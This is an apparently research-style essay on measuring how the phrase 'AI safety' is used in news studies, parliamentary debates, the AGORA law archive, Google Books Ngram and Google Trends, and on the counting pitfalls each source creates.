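The largest group's share depended heavily on the month. In April, May and November 2023, it had 98 of 249 statements, or 39%. In the other nine months it had 54 of 299, or 18%. García-Orosa and colleagues link the peaks to an open letter in March calling for a pause in AI development, a statement in May that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November. The May statement came out on the 30th, so it could have affected only two days of that month's count, but the general pattern is still plausible. Comparing only two months could therefore suggest that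 catastrophe was taking over the debate or that it was receding, depending on the months chosen.

The group is also broader than the catastrophic sense of "AI safety", because it includes disinformation campaigns and espionage. The method would be hard to apply to the phrase itself, because the Spanish word *seguridad* means both "safety" and "security".

Two larger studies, both by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, found much less coverage of catastrophe. They used articles from January 2022 to October 2024 found through GDELT, a project that monitors online news around the world. In each study, OpenAI's GPT-4o selected the articles that describe effects of AI, summarised the harms in each, and categorised every harm. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers a final set of 16,312 articles from 27 countries. About half (50.6%) reported harm to society, such as job losses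 or political manipulation, and 7.24% reported existential risks, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI.

The Spanish study counts statements that contain the word "risk", while the GDELT study counts articles that report any harm. A story about a chatbot giving a patient bad advice would count in the GDELT study even if the journalist never wrote "risk". The gap between 7% and Spain's 28% therefore does not mean that Spanish journalists worry four times as much about AI.

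The other GDELT study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 12,385 articles from six countries. Its categories come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of risks. The two studies place the same kinds of harm under quite different headings.

| Harm in a news story | Category in the six-country study | Category in the 27-country study |
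|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control or wipes out humanity | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Existential |
| A chatbot gives advice on biological weapons | Malicious actors and misuse | Content safety |
| Software discriminates against mortgage applicants of colour | Discrimination and toxicity | Legal and rights-related |
| AI-generated falsehoods mislead voters | Misinformation | Societal |

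Each scheme has a category with "safety" in its name that covers part of the catastrophic sense. The category includes loss of control in the six-country study and help with weapons of mass destruction in the 27-country study, so a chart of either category would mix part of the catastrophic sense with other meanings.

In the six-country study, 20.0% of American articles reported a harm in the AI system safety category. In left-leaning outlets, these articles covered topics such as ChatGPT's crude guardrails, while in right-leaning outlets they covered loss of control and extinction. The category's share of the news could therefore stay the same while its contents changed. If existential risks had the same 7% share in the American articles as in the 27-country sample, they would account for at most about a third of the category.

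The evidence for the political contrast is thin. Allaham and colleagues illustrate it with quotations but do not count the two kinds of story, and right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles. However, the 27-country study points the same way, with 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets reporting existential risks, compared with 6.8% from left-leaning ones.

In the two studies, the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles on their list for six countries and 26.2% of those on their list for 27 countries, because of paywalls and dead links. Older links are more likely to be dead, which would make comparisons between years less reliable.

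The labels in the 27-country study are also less reliable. Two people who independently labelled 1,060 harms agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o matched their labels poorly, with an average F1 of 0.60. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six of the 12 categories in which the model's recall was at least 0.7. They dropped the category for system and operational risks, where they had suggested placing ordinary failures of performance and safety, so their results cannot show how coverage of extinction compares with coverage of everyday malfunctions.

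Two other studies cover change over time, though neither tracks the phrase "AI safety". Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, collected 371,312 newspaper articles published from January 2018 to June 2024 from the ProQuest database. They kept only the sentences near a term for AI, about 84 words per article, and used a program to find themes from how words cluster together. The themes they list for news include "Bias", "Risks" and "X-risk Campaigns" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), but none of them has "safety" in its name.

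Themes found in this way need careful reading. The words closest to "X-risk Campaigns" include "doomsday", but also "autonomous weapons" and "originally appeared", which looks like part of the note newspapers print under reprinted articles. Articles about a campaign against military robots and articles warning about superintelligence would both count toward this theme.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared coverage before and after the chatbot's release using FrameNet, a database that groups words by the kind of situation they evoke. The change in danger-related groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001) and indicates that coverage became more focused on risk, more alarmist, or both. These groups include words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", so the result measures alarm in general. More usefully, a reading of the articles suggested that journalists had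 begun to write about "AI risks" and "AI dangers" more often without explaining which ones they meant. If they treat "AI safety" the same way, even a careful reader would have to mark a growing share of uses as unclear, and estimates of the share that refer to catastrophic risk would become less precise.

People who fear extinction may also choose to talk about other harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that appealing to the public directly about existential risk may not be the best strategy, or even a workable one, because people respond badly to it. If campaigners took this advice, they would talk to journalists about nearer harms, and the share of news about catastrophic risk would fall even though the campaigners still wanted to prevent the same things.

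### What proper names do to a count

Ordinary phrase counts also include proper names, and this became a serious problem in 2023. That November, Britain held the AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States then set up AI Safety Institutes. Any report that names one of them matches a search for "AI safety", even though the journalist did not choose the word "safety" and may not have thought about what it covers.

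Many of those matches disappeared in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The invented figures below assume that journalists' own use of the phrase stays the same after 2023 and that a constant 60% of it is in the catastrophic sense.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
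| Ordinary uses of "AI safety" | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Ordinary uses in the catastrophic sense | 60 | 240 | 240 |
| Matches that are part of a name | 0 | 600 | 50 |
| All matches | 100 | 1,000 | 450 |
| Catastrophic share of ordinary uses | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Catastrophic share if all names count as "other" | 60% | 24% | 53% |

Matches rise tenfold and then fall by more than half, although ordinary use rose only fourfold and never fell. The last row shows severe dilution and then a recovery, neither of which happened. Counting the names as catastrophic, because the summit was about the most advanced systems, would produce the opposite error, with a share of 84% in 2023 and 64% in 2025.

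Names that contain "AI safety" are hard to remove because capital letters don't reliably identify them. Many American newspapers capitalise the main words of every headline, while some writers put "AI safety summit" in lower case. A researcher would need a list of names, including the Center for AI Safety, which news reports tend to name when they mention its extinction statement of May 2023. Counting articles instead of mentions also helps, since one long report on an institute can repeat its name many times.

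The renaming is still evidence about official vocabulary, but a study should count it as one decision by each government, not as thousands of separate choices by the people who later wrote the new name.

### Parliaments

Names can also dominate the record of political debate. In the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar describes first collecting 1,025 British parliamentary speeches from 2015 to July 2022 that mentioned AI. More than 250 came from 2018, when the House of Lords published a report on AI, though many politicians that year mentioned AI only in passing.

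She then looked for words that were much more common in one year than in the whole collection. In 2017 they concerned automation, in 2020 the pandemic, and in 2023 the AI Safety Summit. This method can make "safety" look like the defining idea of a year because one event had the word in its name.

Pretnar Žagar also found that a new group of speeches about the risks of AI appeared around the time of the summit. However, the original collection ended in July 2022, so for December 2022 to April 2024 she used 501 speeches from sessions with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. A debate about AI is more likely to deal with its risks than a debate about hospitals in which somebody mentions AI once, so part of the new interest in risk may come from the change in how she chose speeches.

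Selecting debates by title would also hide disagreement about the meaning of "AI safety". In December 2025 the British MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on a motion that the House had "considered AI safety". According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), Mohamed defined the phrase as "the possibility that AI systems could directly harm or kill people", through weapons, cyberattacks, biological threats or loss of human control. This definition is close to the catastrophic sense, though it does not require mass harm. Mohamed then discussed job losses, fraud and data centres' electricity use before returning to extinction.

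The next MP to make a speech, Sarah Russell, began with the worry that nobody fully understands AI models, including those in military equipment. The rest of her speech was mostly about gender bias, such as image generators that draw female solicitors barely clothed and chatbots that suggest lower freelance rates for women. Ayoub Khan, who followed, said that few things posed a greater risk than artificial general intelligence.

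The phrase appears only once in the motion, but in the speeches several MPs discussed different dangers under that heading, even though the mover had defined it narrowly. This is good evidence that "AI safety" covers a wide range of concerns in Parliament, but not that the range has grown, because a single debate has no earlier baseline. Mohamed also referred to the "AI Security Institute", which a search for "AI safety" would miss. The same reference in a 2024 speech would have matched, because the body was then called the AI Safety Institute.

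*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses close reading to study six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The author listed who testified and grouped the testimony into themes, mainly to investigate industry's influence on early ideas for legislation. This method could reveal what a witness meant by "safety". But two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so the themes partly reflect the subcommittee's agenda. Word counts across the six hearings would have the same problem.

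### Laws and the AGORA archive

The main resource for written law is AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations and standards on AI. *Introducing AGORA* reports that it held several hundred documents when it opened in July 2024. Researchers at MIT have since matched more than 1,000 of its documents to categories of risk, according to CSET. The archive keeps changing, so any figure cited from it should come with the version number. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) had reached version 1.30.0 by June 2026.

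According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's documentation, staff usually divide a document into segments, such as its sections. An annotator reads each segment and uses a codebook of definitions to decide which of 77 tags apply. A second person then reviews the whole document and discusses any disagreement with the first. This should catch mistakes, but the reviewer sees the first person's tags, so the process doesn't produce an independent measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa.

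The risk-factor tags come from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework treats safety as one quality of a trustworthy system, separate from security, privacy, explainability and fairness. A law against biased hiring software should therefore get a bias tag but not necessarily a safety tag. The same organisation's classifier of research papers uses "safety" more broadly and counts work on undesired bias as safety research.

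The tags record what a law does, whatever lawmakers called it. Annotators ignore text without practical effect, including explanatory preambles. If a bill opens with a warning about human extinction but only requires companies to publish reports, the warning doesn't affect the tags. A rise in safety tags would show that lawmakers were regulating certain hazards more often, but not how they used the phrase "AI safety".

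Changes in document length can also distort a trend. AGORA gives a whole document a tag if the tag applies to any of its segments. Suppose each segment independently has a 5% chance of dealing with safety. A document with two segments then has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.95²) of getting a safety tag, and one with 20 segments has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). If laws became longer, the share of documents with a safety tag would rise even if the share of their text about safety stayed the same. Researchers can avoid this by counting segments instead of documents.

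The collection is most complete for American federal law from 2020 onwards, including bills that never passed. It excludes general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Staff add state and foreign documents as they come across them or as users need them, so a growing number of foreign documents in the archive may reflect a growing effort to collect them.

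AGORA could still support an unusually good test of broadening, because it includes the full text of many documents and human-checked tags. Researchers could find every segment that contains "AI safety", remove the names of institutes, and check the segments' other tags. If a rising proportion had tags for bias or privacy, lawmakers would be using the phrase alongside more kinds of harm. Someone would also have to read the segments, since a law can mention safety and privacy in the same section but treat them as different things.

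### Books

Google Books Ngram Viewer charts how often a phrase appears in scanned books. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* words, so "AI safety" is a 2-gram. Its frequency in a given year is the number of times it occurs in that year's books, divided by the total number of 2-grams in them. This corrects for growth in publishing, unlike the raw yearly counts of OpenAI's words, which were not corrected for growth in its website.

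Google Books Ngram data is attractive for its scale. According to *Using the Google Books Ngram Corpus to Study Social Evolution*, it draws on a collection of 30 million books that Google has scanned from the world's largest libraries. Richter and colleagues (2025) list linguistics, psychology and philosophy among the fields that study word frequencies in this way. Nobody appears to have published an Ngram series for "AI safety".

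The collection is large but not representative. Libraries hold many books that few people read, and a bestseller has no more weight in the chart than an obscure monograph of the same length. The mix of books also changes from year to year. Suppose "AI safety" occurs 50 times per billion 2-grams in technical books and never in other books. If technical books supply 10% of the text in one year and 20% in a later one, the overall frequency doubles from 5 to 10 per billion, even though the phrase has become no more common in either kind of book.

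Errors matter most for a rare phrase. If a library catalogue gives the wrong date for a recent book, the phrase can seem to appear decades before anybody used it. Misread letters can cause real uses to be missed. Google also leaves out phrases that occur in fewer than 40 books, so a specialist phrase can be in print for years before it appears on the chart.

The viewer's default setting makes timing hard to judge, because it smooths the line by averaging each year with the three years on either side. Suppose a phrase is absent through 2020 and reaches 70 per billion in 2021. The smoothed value for 2018 is the average of the seven years from 2015 to 2021, which is 10 per billion, so the line starts to rise three years before the phrase appears. Setting the smoothing to zero avoids this, so it is the better setting for checking whether a rise came before or after an event such as the release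 of ChatGPT.

A chart may not be repeatable. Google added a new dataset in July 2024 and warns that charts can change when it adds datasets or books or improves its text recognition. The 2009, 2012 and 2019 versions remain available through special search commands. The July 2024 update also raised the maximum length of a search from five words to seven, which would allow "AI safety" to be compared with longer phrases such as "existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence", if enough books contain them. The viewer shows only frequencies, so finding out what an author meant by "AI safety" requires opening the book.

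### Web searches

Google Trends is the easiest of these tools to use and the easiest to misread. Its charts show a term's share of searches, scaled so that the highest point is 100. If *q* is the number of sampled searches for the term in a period and *Q* is the number of all sampled searches, the value on the chart is

100 × (*q*/*Q*) / (the highest *q*/*Q* on the chart).

This scaling makes every point depend on the highest one, even if that peak comes years later. If searches for a phrase grow from 2 per million in 2016 to 10 per million in 2022, and a news event then pushes them to 500 per million in 2025, the 2025 peak lowers the scaled values for the earlier years.

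| Year | Searches per million | Chart ending in 2022 | Chart ending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 2018 | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| 2020 | 6 | 60 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| 2025 | 500 | | 100 |

The shorter chart shows fivefold growth. On the longer one, the same years appear as a flat line at the bottom, and the 50% increase between 2018 and 2020 is lost to rounding. A reader could easily conclude that nobody was interested before 2025. According to the Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends*, adding another term for comparison also changes the highest point. Charting "AI safety" beside "ChatGPT" would probably flatten the "AI safety" line in the same way.

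Researchers can recover the early detail by joining charts that share a year. In the example, 2022 is 100 on the short chart and 2 on the long one, so dividing the short chart's values by 50 puts both on the same scale. The result is imprecise because the values are rounded. The 2 could stand for anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so the 2025 peak could be anywhere from 40 to 67 times the 2022 level. The error is smaller when the charts are joined at a year in which both have high values.

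Google Trends topics merge different names for the same thing, so they are better for comparing interest across languages than for tracking one phrase. The OECD uses them for such comparisons, as it explains in *Google Trends Data*, a note on its AI website.

Proper names are also a problem with a plain search term in Trends. Without quotation marks, Trends includes searches that contain both words along with others, so "ai safety summit" and "ai safety institute jobs" count towards "ai safety". Quotation marks fix the word order but still allow extra words. Users can exclude words with a minus sign, as in "ai safety" -summit -institute. Comparing the line with and without the exclusions would show how much of a rise came from people looking up an event or an organisation.

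Searches may not follow the news closely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI since the release of ChatGPT have increased public interest in regulating it. People who search for "AI safety" may also be students looking for a course or employees looking for their company's rules, and they may have no view about extinction. A survey could ask people what they wanted to find, which Google Trends does not record.

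The only published observation about the phrase itself seems to be a question on the LessWrong forum, *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, which describes a sharp rise on Google Trends for both "AI risk" and "AI safety" on 5 June 2025. Interest stayed high until 2 August, when it fell back to its earlier path of steady growth. The post doesn't give the region or the other settings, so nobody can reproduce the chart exactly.

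The European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems that one reader suggested as the cause opened on 6 June, a day after the rise, and another comment pointed out that its six-week length did not fit the sudden drop. The removal of "AI Safety" from the American institute's name in the same week as the jump might explain a few days of curiosity but not eight weeks. Searches for two different terms started and stopped rising suddenly, which looks more like automated searches or a change in Google's data than a change in public opinion, though there is no direct evidence for either. Apart from those eight weeks, the post describes steady growth in the share of searches for "AI safety", which supports the claim that interest in the phrase has grown.
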